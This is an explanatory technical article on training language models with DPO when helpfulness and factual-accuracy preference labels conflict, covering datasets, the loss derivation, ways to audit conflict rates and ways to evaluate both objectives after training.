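# Training one language model on conflicting preferences for helpfulness and factual accuracy

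## Helpfulness labels, accuracy labels and how DPO learns from them

Preference training is a late stage in making a chat assistant, after a language model has learned to predict text and imitate sample answers. Developers train the model on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, and adjust its weights so that it favours answers like the chosen ones. People or other language models label which answer is better. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, is a comparatively simple way to train on these pairs. Developers still rely on it; the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a family of Japanese and English models trained with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, without reinforcement learning. Problems arise when some labels are based on helpfulness and others on factual accuracy, and the two criteria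 favour different answers.

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the capital of Australia. One answer reads "The capital of Australia is Sydney, its largest and most iconic city", and the other reads "Canberra". A judge who looks for a full, confident reply and doesn't check the fact chooses Sydney, while a judge who checks it chooses Canberra. The two judges give the same answers opposite labels, which makes them a conflicting pair.

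A strong judge model will catch this error. The example represents questions where the mistake is harder to see, such as those about the holding of a minor court case or the interaction between two drugs, and where an unsure judge accepts a fluent answer as correct.

### Helpfulness, accuracy and honesty about uncertainty

The most concrete definitions of helpfulness and accuracy come from the written scales judges use. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 rate answers on such scales, and in *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had people do it. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models, prints a full set of scales adapted from UltraFeedback, and *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) still follows those guidelines.

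Helpfulness is how well an answer gives the user what they wanted. HelpSteer's helpfulness scale does not mention facts, and its top mark goes to an answer "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for". On the Tulu 3 scale, by contrast, answers with significant inaccuracies or fabricated content get the lowest mark, however comprehensive they are. A judge who follows that scale and knows Australian geography gives the answer "Sydney" a low mark for helpfulness as well as accuracy, so the two labels no longer conflict.

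Opposite helpfulness and accuracy labels can have two causes. The helpfulness judge may have missed a factual error, in which case the helpfulness label is wrong. Or the judge may have used a standard that leaves out correctness, or no written standard at all, as when a user clicks a thumbs-up. In that case, both labels are right about what they measure. Anyone repairing a dataset needs to know which cause applies.

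Factual accuracy, or truthfulness, means that an answer's claims are true. On the Tulu 3 scale, an answer also loses marks for contradicting the prompt or itself. HelpSteer's nearest equivalent, correctness, is broader still. It requires an answer to contain no false statements and to cover everything the instruction asked for, so an answer with no errors can lose marks for leaving something out. Chaduvula and colleagues use a much cruder measure, a factuality flag that is 0 for a factual answer and 1 for one with hallucinated content.

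An answer is honest about uncertainty when the confidence it expresses matches its chance of being right. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) defines the target as exact equality, so 80% of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence should be right. A wrong answer can still be fairly honest if it expresses doubt, as in "Possibly Sydney, but I'm not sure." The Tulu 3 honesty scale gives 1 to a confident and entirely wrong answer, 3 to "I don't know", 4 to a correct but hesitant answer, and 5 to a correct and confident one.

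People rely on confident answers far more often than hedged ones. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer when they saw only its opening words. They did so 0% of the time when it began "I am not confident, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's". Relying on an answer is different from preferring it, but the gap suggests how people's quick choices between answers could reward confidence.

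*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives more direct evidence that preference labels reflect traits nobody asked for. It graded existing preference pairs for agreeableness and found the preferred answer more agreeable, on average, in every dataset tested. The absolute rates changed a good deal when two further models did the grading (one grader flagged inappropriate agreement in 42% of answers, another in 31%), but the direction of the gap never did. Agreeable answers aren't necessarily false, but a label that partly tracks agreement is a poor proxy for truth when the user is mistaken.

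### What UltraFeedback and HelpSteer contain

UltraFeedback contains 63,967 prompts, each with four answers from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, seeing all four answers to a prompt together to keep its ratings consistent. In a separate pass, it critiqued each answer on its own and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10.

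DPO needs one label per pair, so someone has to reduce the five numbers to a single score. Cui and colleagues averaged the four ratings to train one version of their reward model, a model that scores answers. The version of the dataset common in DPO training instead uses the single overall score from the critique pass, as *SP^2DPO* (2026) specifies. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes how the pairs are made: the highest-scored answer becomes the chosen one, and the rejected one is drawn at random from the other three. This gives about 61,100 training pairs, which were used to train the open chatbot Zephyr-7B-β.

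The preferences in a standard training set can depend heavily on which score is used to choose the better answer. The data-annotation company Argilla found answers that had scored a perfect 10 despite very negative critiques, so it rebuilt the labels from the mean of the four ratings. This changed the chosen answer in about half of the cases. The faulty scores can explain only a little of that, since Argilla had traced roughly 2,000 of them. Ties and GPT-4's inconsistency between two passes presumably explain much of the rest.

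In 2026, *Helpful or Safe?* tested what information the collapsed label keeps by re-scoring 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with other reward models. Two general-purpose models reproduced the chosen-over-rejected order 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, while a scorer trained on safety data matched it only 45.2% of the time. Since 45.2% is close to the 50% expected by chance, the label seems more likely to contain almost no information about safety than to oppose it. The test covered safety, not accuracy, but the collapse works the same way for any quality that goes into the label.

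HelpSteer is smaller, and its ratings come from people. About 200 annotators in the United States rated 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, scoring each answer on its own. Correctness and helpfulness correlate strongly, at 0.85. In the successor dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), that correlation rose to 0.94, while the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell from 0.26 to 0.06. Careful annotators, then, mostly do not rate false answers as helpful. The two labels conflict in a minority of pairs, and the size of that minority depends on who labelled the answers and what instructions they had.

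The overlap is only partial, though. Wang and colleagues trained models that take the ratings as input, then left out one rating at a time. Without the helpfulness rating, the score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 0.561 to 0.575, while the score on MT Bench, a ten-point test of general helpfulness, fell from 7.54 to 7.17. Without the correctness rating, both scores fell, to 0.547 and 6.92. The rise on TruthfulQA is small and the comparison rests on single runs, so it is suggestive at best. But it fits the idea that optimizing for helpfulness slightly reduces accuracy, whereas accuracy labels help with both.

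Other pipelines also reduce several judgements to one label. In the second DPO round described in the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), a judge model rated each answer's accuracy, style and level of detail separately from 1 to 5 as part of labelling it positive or negative. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) write in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* that most pipelines collapse several signals into a single objective.

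### From labels to a trained model

The mathematics starts with a model of choice that predates language models by decades. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

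Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

This formula gives each answer a single reward, which causes a problem when labels are mixed. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a Bradley–Terry label records which answer won but not which quality decided it. If some judges chose for detail and others for truth, training can only fit a single score to the mixture.

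The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses the formula in two stages. Developers first train a reward model to give chosen answers higher scores than rejected ones, by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. Then they let the language model write answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to maximize

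$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is a penalty that grows as the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, moves away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model. Without this penalty, the language model would drift into strange text that the reward model was not trained to score.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the two stages fold into one. The penalized objective has an exact solution: the best model is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that relation for the reward gives

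$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it sums over every possible answer. But it depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that involves nothing but the probabilities of the two answers under two models:

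$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \sigma(\beta m)\big], \qquad m = d(y_w) - d(y_l), \qquad d(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $D$ is the dataset of preference pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, assigns to the whole answer $y$ after the prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model. Logarithms are natural. $d(y)$ is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began. The margin $m$ is how much more the trained model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one than the reference model does. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model. Wang and colleagues used 0.2 in their DPO baselines.

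Now take the Canberra pair with the accuracy label, $\beta = 0.1$, and some invented but plausible log-probabilities partway through training:

| Answer | Reference model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" (chosen) | −2.0 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| The Sydney sentence (rejected) | −14.0 | −16.5 | −2.5 |

The margin is 0.5 − (−2.5) = 3.0. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.3, and $\sigma(0.3)$ = 0.574, so the loss on this pair is −log 0.574 = 0.554. Before training, the two models were identical, so the margin was 0 and the loss was log 2, or 0.693. The reference model already gave "Canberra" a far higher probability than the Sydney sentence, largely because one word is easier to predict than twelve. That difference doesn't lower the loss, which depends only on how much the trained model's log-probabilities have changed from the reference model's. Lowering the log-probability of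 the Sydney sentence contributed 2.5 of the 3.0 margin.

The helpfulness label swaps the chosen and rejected responses. The same model now has a margin of −3.0 and a loss of 0.854, and the next training step pushes it in the opposite direction from the last one.

The size of each DPO step depends on the pair. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, scaled by a constant $\beta$ and a weight of $\sigma(-\beta \times \text{margin})$. In the example, the weight is 0.43 under the accuracy label and 0.57 under the helpfulness label. The weight is largest for pairs that the model currently has in the wrong order, which is sensible when the labels are clean.

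### Three kinds of conflict

Conflicting pairs are the easiest kind to define. In *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) represent each item as a prompt, two answers and one label per objective. The label is 1 or −1, depending on which answer is better on that objective. An item is in conflict if any two of its labels differ, as in the Sydney and Canberra example. The conflict ratio is the share of such items in a dataset, and Li and colleagues found that raising it lowers performance on both objectives. Identifying conflicts this way requires both labels for every pair.

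A dataset with a conflict ratio of zero can still train a model toward opposite traits, because different pairs may reward them on the same kind of prompt. Suppose the prompt in a helpfulness pair is a question about what one blood-pressure drug does. The chosen answer has five paragraphs, including doses and side effects, and the rejected answer is a two-line summary. The prompt in an accuracy pair is about another blood-pressure drug. Its chosen answer is brief and refers the reader to the leaflet for the dose, and its rejected answer is long and states a wrong dose. Both labels are correct and neither pair contradicts itself, but the first pair rewards detail about drugs and the second rewards caution about them.

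How severe this conflict is probably depends on whether the model can tell its reliable details from its guesses. If it can, it could learn to give the reliable details and leave out the guesses, which satisfies both preference pairs. Otherwise, it will learn length and tone much more easily, and the two pairs favor opposite lengths and tones.

The last kind of conflict arises when each objective has its own prompts. Accuracy labels are easiest to collect where a reference answer exists, as in trivia or mathematics, and helpfulness labels where people chat. For UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues took prompts from TruthfulQA and FalseQA for truthfulness, and from collections such as ShareGPT and UltraChat for instruction-following and helpfulness. They then rated every answer on all four qualities, so later users can still compare the ratings on the same answer. Many projects don't rate every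 answer on every quality. Shen and colleagues, for instance, curate a separate preference dataset for each objective. The labels then have no shared pair on which to disagree, and the objectives can interfere only through the weights that all prompts share. For example, a model rewarded for one-word answers to trivia questions may turn terse in conversation. The model can still learn to respond differently to each kind of prompt, so there is some reason to expect this conflict to be milder than contradictory labels on a single pair.

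### Weighted sums and the Pareto front

Scalarization combines several scores or losses into one number, usually by a weighted sum. It can be applied to labels before training starts. Suppose a helpfulness judge who missed the error gives the Sydney answer 4 out of 5 and "Canberra" 2, while an accuracy judge gives them 2 and 5. With weight $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on accuracy, Sydney totals $2 + 2w$ and Canberra $5 - 3w$. The totals are equal at $w = 0.6$, so the combined label favors Canberra below that weight and Sydney above it. The resulting preference pair looks equally certain in both cases. A plain average sets $w$ to 0.5 by default.

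It can also happen during training. Developers may add up rewards, or they may compute a DPO loss for each objective and minimize $w_1\mathcal{L}_1 + w_2\mathcal{L}_2$, which Li and colleagues treat as the naive baseline. Each choice of weights yields a different model. To compare the models one needs both scores, as in this invented case of five models marked out of ten:

| Model | Helpfulness | Accuracy | Sum, helpfulness weight 0.8 | Sum, weight 0.5 | Sum, weight 0.2 |
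|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 7.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| E | 8 | 4 | 7.2 | 6.0 | 4.8 |

Model D is a worse choice than B however the two scores are weighted, because B is higher on both. For each of the other four models, any model that scores higher on one objective scores lower on the other. These four form the Pareto front, the set of achievable results in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. A training method that moves a model from D's scores to B's improves both helpfulness and accuracy. Moving from B to A improves one and lowers the other, so whether it is worthwhile depends on what the model is for.

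Model E is on the front, but no weighted sum of helpfulness and accuracy ranks it first. A ranks first when helpfulness has more than two thirds of the weight, and B or C ranks first below that. Someone who wanted E's balance would therefore never find it by adjusting the weight.

There is also an argument against weighing accuracy against helpfulness at all. In *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, Zhou, Chen and He (2026) accept a single combined score only where the objectives are measurable, comparable, stable across contexts and legitimate to trade against each other. They also hold that reassurance is no reason to reinforce a false answer. That seems plainly right for the Sydney answer, which names the wrong city and should not be preferred for its charm, even with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness. The argument is weaker for a long, useful answer with one trivial slip, where most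 readers would accept the trade. The obvious alternative to a weight is a minimum standard. The LLM-jp-4 team used one to filter its fine-tuning data before DPO. A judge model rated each answer on accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality, and the team kept only answers with full marks on all five.

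## Measuring conflict in the data and both objectives after training

A developer can only guess at a weight or a minimum standard without knowing how many pairs in the dataset conflict and on what kinds of prompts. A dataset with one label per pair doesn't contain this information, so an audit has to start by collecting separate labels for helpfulness and accuracy.

### Auditing a set of preference pairs

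The audit has four steps.

1. Label each pair for helpfulness on a written scale that leaves out correctness, and allow ties. Existing labels will do only if the people or models who made them judged helpfulness alone.
2. Give each answer a factuality flag (0 for factual, 1 for not). The judge should see one answer at a time and should not know which one the helpfulness label chose.
3. Count the pairs by their two flags, writing the flag of the more helpful answer first. In a (1,0) pair the more helpful answer is false and the other is factual, so this is the conflicting combination.
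4. Divide the number of (1,0) pairs by the number of all pairs, for the whole dataset and again for each type of prompt.

A single judge that reads both answers and weighs everything at once hides the conflicts, though it would cost less. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) told six open-weight models which of two answers was better on each of five criteria. The models were to name a winner only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and otherwise to defer. With reasoning switched off, all six handled every clear case correctly, yet they named a winner on 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicting pairs. In the 577 cases where a model chose the same answer after the order was swapped, that answer was always the one that won more criteria, even though the prompt explicitly forbade choosing on that basis.

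Reasoning nearly eliminated these violations, leaving 2 in 9,720 judgements. But those tests gave the models the criterion scores. When GPT-6.1-sol had to read the answers and the rubric had no rule for trade-offs, it named a winner in 29.8% of 400 verified conflicts without stating the trade-off it had assumed. It seems safer to ask the model for one score per objective and compare the scores with a few lines of code.

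Here is the audit on an invented set of 10,000 pairs, with no ties on helpfulness:

| Type of prompt | Pairs | (0,0) both factual | (0,1) only the less helpful one false | (1,0) only the more helpful one false | (1,1) both false | Conflict ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 2,000 | 900 | 500 | 240 | 360 | 12% |
| Medical and legal questions | 1,000 | 300 | 250 | 220 | 230 | 22% |
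| Mathematics and code | 2,000 | 900 | 720 | 80 | 300 | 4% |
| Explanations and how-to | 2,000 | 1,150 | 420 | 200 | 230 | 10% |
| Creative writing and chat | 3,000 | 2,750 | 110 | 60 | 80 | 2% |
| All | 10,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 8% |

The overall ratio of 8% describes none of the rows well. Medical and legal questions make up a tenth of the data but more than a quarter of the conflicts. Someone who saw only the overall ratio might reasonably ignore the problem.

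The conflict rate also depends on which pairs are counted. In 7,200 pairs the two flags are equal, so they show no preference about accuracy. In the other 2,800, the answer labeled more helpful was the false one 29% of the time, and 47% of the time on medical and legal questions. A developer who plans to train on accuracy labels should look at the rate among these 2,800 pairs, because only they will supply accuracy labels.

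Yes-or-no flags also miss some conflicts. An answer with one wrong date gets the same flag as an answer with five invented court cases. Counting the errors would rank the two answers, and some of the 1,200 (1,1) pairs would then be classed as conflicting.

The audit has to come before anyone rebalances the data. Chaduvula and colleagues publish flag counts for their 45,000 training pairs: 15,000 with both answers factual, 20,000 with only the rejected answer false, and 10,000 with both false. The team made these counts after adding synthetic errors, balancing the flag combinations and swapping the labels of every (1,0) pair, in which only the preferred answer was false, so they don't measure how common conflict was in the original data.

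Many datasets label each pair for only one objective. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, estimate the missing preferences. They train a small reward model on each objective's own pairs and use it to score the pairs labeled for other objectives. For a pair with an accuracy label, the helpfulness model estimates how much better or worse the chosen answer is than the rejected one. They rescale each estimated gap to lie between −1 and 1, add up the gaps for all the other objectives, and reverse the sign, so a positive score marks a likely conflict. With only these two objectives, if the helpfulness model puts the accurate answer 0.6 below the other, the pair scores +0.6. Errors in the reward models carry over into the score, but it also estimates the size of each conflict, which helps an auditor decide what to check by hand.

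### Measured rates of conflict

Published figures vary widely, partly because they compare different things:

| Dataset | Labels compared | Pairs in conflict | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | Any of three ratings | 11.9% | Li and colleagues |
| HelpSteer | Any of four ratings | 15.9% | Li and colleagues |
| HelpSteer | Any of all five ratings | 17.9% | Li and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback | Helpfulness and honesty | 24.2% | Shen and colleagues |
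| UltraFeedback | Single qualities and the overall preference | Nearly 30% | Zhang and colleagues |
| BeaverTails | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 53.8% | Li and colleagues |

The UltraFeedback figure for helpfulness and honesty is probably the closest of these to a measurement of conflict between helpfulness and factual accuracy, though none measures it directly. In BeaverTails, a set of questions about safety, the two labels are actually opposed. They differ on slightly more than half of the pairs, while unrelated labels would differ on half.

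The rise across the HelpSteer rows follows from the counting rule. A clash between any two ratings counts as a conflict, so an extra rating can add conflicts but never remove one. A ratio for five objectives therefore shouldn't be compared with a ratio for two.

The handling of ties can affect the conflict ratio even more. For training on HelpSteer, Li and colleagues kept only the correctness and verbosity ratings, left out overlong answers, and dropped every pair with a tie on either rating, which left 970 training pairs. At a later stage they worked on 582 conflicting pairs, which is 60% of the 970 if, as seems likely, they all came from the training set. That share is much higher than the 17.9%, even though the 17.9% already includes conflicts between correctness and verbosity. Dropping the ties probably explains most of the difference, since a tied pair can add to the total but never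 counts as a conflict. Anyone who reports a conflict ratio should also report how they handled ties.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the conflict mainly to poor data quality rather than real disagreement between the objectives, but they build that view into their definition of a conflict, so their figure can't confirm it. Shen and colleagues describe a conflict that better labelling wouldn't remove. A user supplies a news passage and asks what Real Madrid's president thinks about Ronaldo's contract. A model trained for helpfulness gives a more satisfying answer by adding speculation about the player's future, while a model trained for honesty keeps to what the passage states. A careful judge could prefer either answer, depending on whether they were rating helpfulness or honesty.

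### How a high correlation can hide conflict

In UltraFeedback, the helpfulness and honesty scores correlate at 0.715, which sounds like near agreement. Shen and colleagues still found opposite preferences in 24.2% of samples. There is no contradiction here. Suppose the gap between two answers in helpfulness and the gap in honesty follow a joint bell curve with correlation $\rho$. The chance that the two gaps have opposite signs is then

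$$P(\text{opposite signs}) = \frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi}$$

The formula gives 50% when $\rho = 0$ and zero when $\rho = 1$, but it falls slowly in between. A correlation of 0.715 gives 24.6%, almost exactly the measured figure. The correlation between helpfulness and truthfulness in the same data is only 0.490, which would mean opposite preferences in about 34% of pairs. Even the 0.85 correlation between helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer would mean opposite preferences in 18%. Real ratings are whole numbers with many ties, so the formula is only a rough guide. It is mainly useful as a warning that a correlation most researchers would call strong can still leave thousands of conflicting pairs.

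Differences between prompts can hide conflict more completely. Suppose one answer to an easy prompt scores 5 for helpfulness and 4 for accuracy, and the other scores 4 and 5. The two answers to a hard prompt score 2 and 1, and 1 and 2. The correlation across the four answers is 0.8, because both answers to the easy prompt score high on both measures and both answers to the hard one score low. Both pairs are conflicting pairs, so the conflict ratio is 100%. DPO compares only answers to the same prompt, so it can't use the agreement across prompts that produces the 0.8 correlation.

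### Making and checking accuracy labels

The cheapest accuracy label comes from a model that reads the whole answer and returns a flag. The label's quality depends heavily on the model's instructions. Chaduvula and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be an extremely strict judge and to flag factual errors, vague reasoning, unverifiable statements and missing critical facts. Under these instructions, the one-word answer "Canberra" could be flagged as incomplete. Such a flag partly measures thoroughness, so it will show conflicts where a user liked a short, true answer and hide conflicts where both objectives reward detail.

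A small error rate in the judge can produce a large share of false conflicts. Suppose the counts in the invented audit are correct, and a second judge catches every false answer but also wrongly flags one factual answer in ten. In 9% of the 6,000 pairs with two factual answers, it will flag only the more helpful answer, which adds 540 false conflicts. It will also miss 80 of the 800 real conflicts by flagging the factual answer as well. The measured total is 1,260, or 12.6%, and 43% of those are false. The effect is largest for creative writing and chat, where the measured ratio rises from 2% to about 10%, because nearly all the answers there were factual and the judge had more chances to flag one wrongly.

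Claim-by-claim checking is slower, but it lets an auditor see which claim caused a flag and look it up again. The checker splits an answer into separate statements, looks up each one in a trusted reference, and combines the results. The Sydney answer contains a false claim about the capital, a true claim about size, and an opinion ("most iconic") that the checker should skip.

If one failed claim is enough to flag an answer, longer answers are flagged more often even when each claim is equally reliable. A checker that wrongly rejects 3% of true claims will flag 14% of entirely true answers with five claims and 46% of those with twenty. Longer answers also tend to win on helpfulness, so these false flags look like conflict between the two objectives. Using the share of failed claims avoids this problem, but it can hide one dangerous error among nineteen harmless true claims.

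For summaries, the reference can be the source text. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) uses HHEM-2.1-Open, a small classifier that detects unsupported claims in a summary, and counts summaries that score above 0.5 as factual. This tests only faithfulness to the source, so a faithful summary of a mistaken article would pass.

Human review is the usual check on both methods, but it is less reliable than its reputation suggests. For *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test looked for factual errors in summaries. Their agreement on whether a summary had any error was 0.53 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For intrinsic errors, where the summary distorts something in the source, it was only 0.19. Wording also affects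 reviewers. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive the answers were and found that assertiveness distorted the errors annotators marked. A reviewer who works from memory may therefore repeat the mistake that made the helpfulness label wrong, so reviewers need references and time to use them.

Judges should also be checked separately on each type of prompt. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, found that GPT-4o's preferences differed more from human preferences on human-written instructions than on prompts from open datasets. A judge validated only on trivia may do much worse on legal questions, where the conflict ratio matters most.

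Some disagreement would appear even if both labels measured the same thing. In HelpSteer2, according to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), annotators split over which answer was more helpful overall in 24% of pairs. If two labels always agree in truth but each is wrong 10% of the time, independently, they will still differ on 18% of pairs (0.1 × 0.9, twice). In general, let $q$ be the chance that exactly one of the two labels is wrong. If the errors are as common on conflicting pairs as on others, a measured ratio $c_m$ corresponds to a true ratio of

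$$c = \frac{c_m - q}{1 - 2q}$$

If the measured conflict ratio is 24% and $q$ is 18%, the true ratio is about 9%. To estimate $q$, an auditor can have a few hundred pairs carefully relabelled for each objective and count the mistakes in the original labels.

It also matters whether the same person supplies both labels. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref as a dataset of 10,461 pairs with four annotations each, two from people with graduate degrees in the relevant field and two from crowdworkers. Every annotation records separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Pan and colleagues predicted each annotator's overall choice from that annotator's own separate scores, naming a winner only when no score favored the other response. The prediction was wrong in 0.6% of cases. When they applied the same rule to the average scores of the other annotators, it was wrong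 in 28.8%.

A team that collects helpfulness labels from one group and accuracy labels from another will therefore mistake some disagreement between the groups for conflict between the objectives. Using one group for both can also distort the measurement, since someone who likes an answer may rate it higher on both scales. A reasonable compromise is to have the same people score a sample for both objectives, in separate sittings, and measure how much the conflict ratio changes.

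A related fault occurs when something like style decides a label that should reflect one criterion. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) checks individual pairs for this by comparing the gap between the two answers on the stated criterion with the gap in their overall quality. If the overall gap is large and the criterion gap is small, the label probably reflects something other than the criterion.

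### Testing both objectives after training

A trained model needs at least one helpfulness score and one accuracy score, reported separately, including on prompts unlike the training data. Janiak and colleagues trained an older 7-billion-parameter model with several preference methods and found about the same factuality for all of them on familiar prompts. On new kinds of prompt, factuality differed between methods, and DPO was among the best. Chaduvula and colleagues' factuality-aware variant of DPO cut the hallucination rate of Qwen3-8B from 42.4% to 8.4% on held-out prompts from their own dataset, but on AlpacaEval, a general test of 805 prompts, the rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. That increase is around ten answers and may be partly chance, but it could not have been predicted from the held-out result.

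General test sets contain few conflicts, so a model can do well on them without choosing between the objectives. To test how the model handles conflicts, an evaluator can set aside some conflicting pairs before training, along with every other pair that shares their prompts. The evaluator can then compute the margin on each conflicting pair to see whether training moved the model toward the accurate answer or the one people found more helpful. The evaluator can also have the model write new answers to the same prompts and score them on both objectives. This second test matters more, because a model may favour the accurate answer in a pair but write something entirely different itself.

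These pairs need checking by hand. In the invented audit where the judge flagged too many conflicts, 43% of the apparent conflicts were false, and a test set drawn from them would penalize models for being right. With 200 pairs, a result of 50% also has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the set can reveal only large changes.

Shen and colleagues collected 7,500 UltraFeedback pairs on which helpfulness and honesty conflict, and they report results for this subset in a separate table. The untrained base model has the same scores there as in their main results, 0.5800 for helpfulness and 0.3042 for honesty. Two different sets of test prompts are unlikely to give identical figures to four decimal places, so it seems the conflicting pairs were the training data and the test prompts stayed the same. That is a good way to study how conflict affects training, but it doesn't show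 how a model behaves on the contested prompts themselves.

#### Length

Longer answers can score higher on helpfulness without being more useful, and they have more chances to contain an error. Training that only makes answers shorter may therefore appear to trade helpfulness for accuracy. Zhang and colleagues control for length twice. When they train their reward models, they balance pairs in which the chosen answer is longer with pairs in which it is shorter, and apply a penalty proportional to the difference in length. When they test the final model on AlpacaEval 2, they report both its ordinary win rate against a baseline and a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often it would win if the answers were equally long.

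A simpler check is to group the test answers by length and compare models within each group. If the accuracy gain disappears, the model has learned to say less. Software should measure the length, since model judges do this poorly. In a human check of 1,920 answers, Janiak and colleagues found that the judgments of Llama-3.1-70B, their model judge, matched people's 98.4% of the time on safety and 77.6% on factuality, but only 63.2% on conciseness.

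#### Declining to answer

A model that declines every question never states a falsehood. Hallucination rates reward this unless the evaluator counts declined questions separately. Consider two invented models on the same 1,000 factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, share of all questions | Right, share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 700 | 300 | 0 | 30% | 70% |
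| Q | 500 | 100 | 400 | 10% | 83% |

Q makes a third as many errors as P, and a larger share of its answers are correct. But if P also gets 500 right on the 600 questions that Q attempted, then Q is no more accurate than P on those questions. It has given up 200 right answers to avoid 200 wrong ones, a trade that makes sense where errors are dangerous, as in a pharmacy, but not in a pub quiz. Readers need the full set of counts to judge that trade, and a comparison on the questions both models attempted to see whether any knowledge changed.

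The judge's treatment of refusals needs checking too. Chaduvula and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption. The model trained with ordinary DPO complied and scored 1 out of 10 for factuality, while their model refused and scored 9. The judge justified the low score on the grounds that the answer promoted illegal and unethical actions, which is a fair complaint but unrelated to factual accuracy. Some of the measured fall in hallucination may therefore come from refusals like this one.

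Tests should include questions that the model has no reason to decline. Janiak and colleagues report a false rejection rate, the share of harmless prompts that a model declines to answer. The same measure works for factual questions with well-known answers, where saying "I'm not sure" is unhelpful and not especially honest.

#### Comparing fronts

Averaging the helpfulness and accuracy scores at the end would discard the information gained by testing them separately. Models A and D in the earlier table have the same average, but only A is on the Pareto front.

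Li and colleagues avoid this by testing every method at six weights, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and plotting both scores for each resulting model. The points trace the method's Pareto front. If one method's front lies above and to the right of another's throughout, that method is better whatever the user's priorities. If the fronts cross, each method is better for some users. A method that yields only one model gets one point, and the fair comparison is with the other method's models with similar helpfulness or accuracy.

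Small gaps between fronts may be noise. Shen and colleagues ran each training method three times, and the standard deviations for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness reached 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. A gain of 0.01 at a single weight is therefore weak evidence that a new front is better.

### Using graders that did not make the labels

Chaduvula and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to flag the training data and then to score the trained models for both helpfulness and factuality. To support this choice, they compared its factuality scores with human annotations on a sample of outputs and found a correlation of 0.8. That is respectable for a judge used at only one stage, but it doesn't establish whether GPT-4o-mini can fairly assess models that learned from its own labels.

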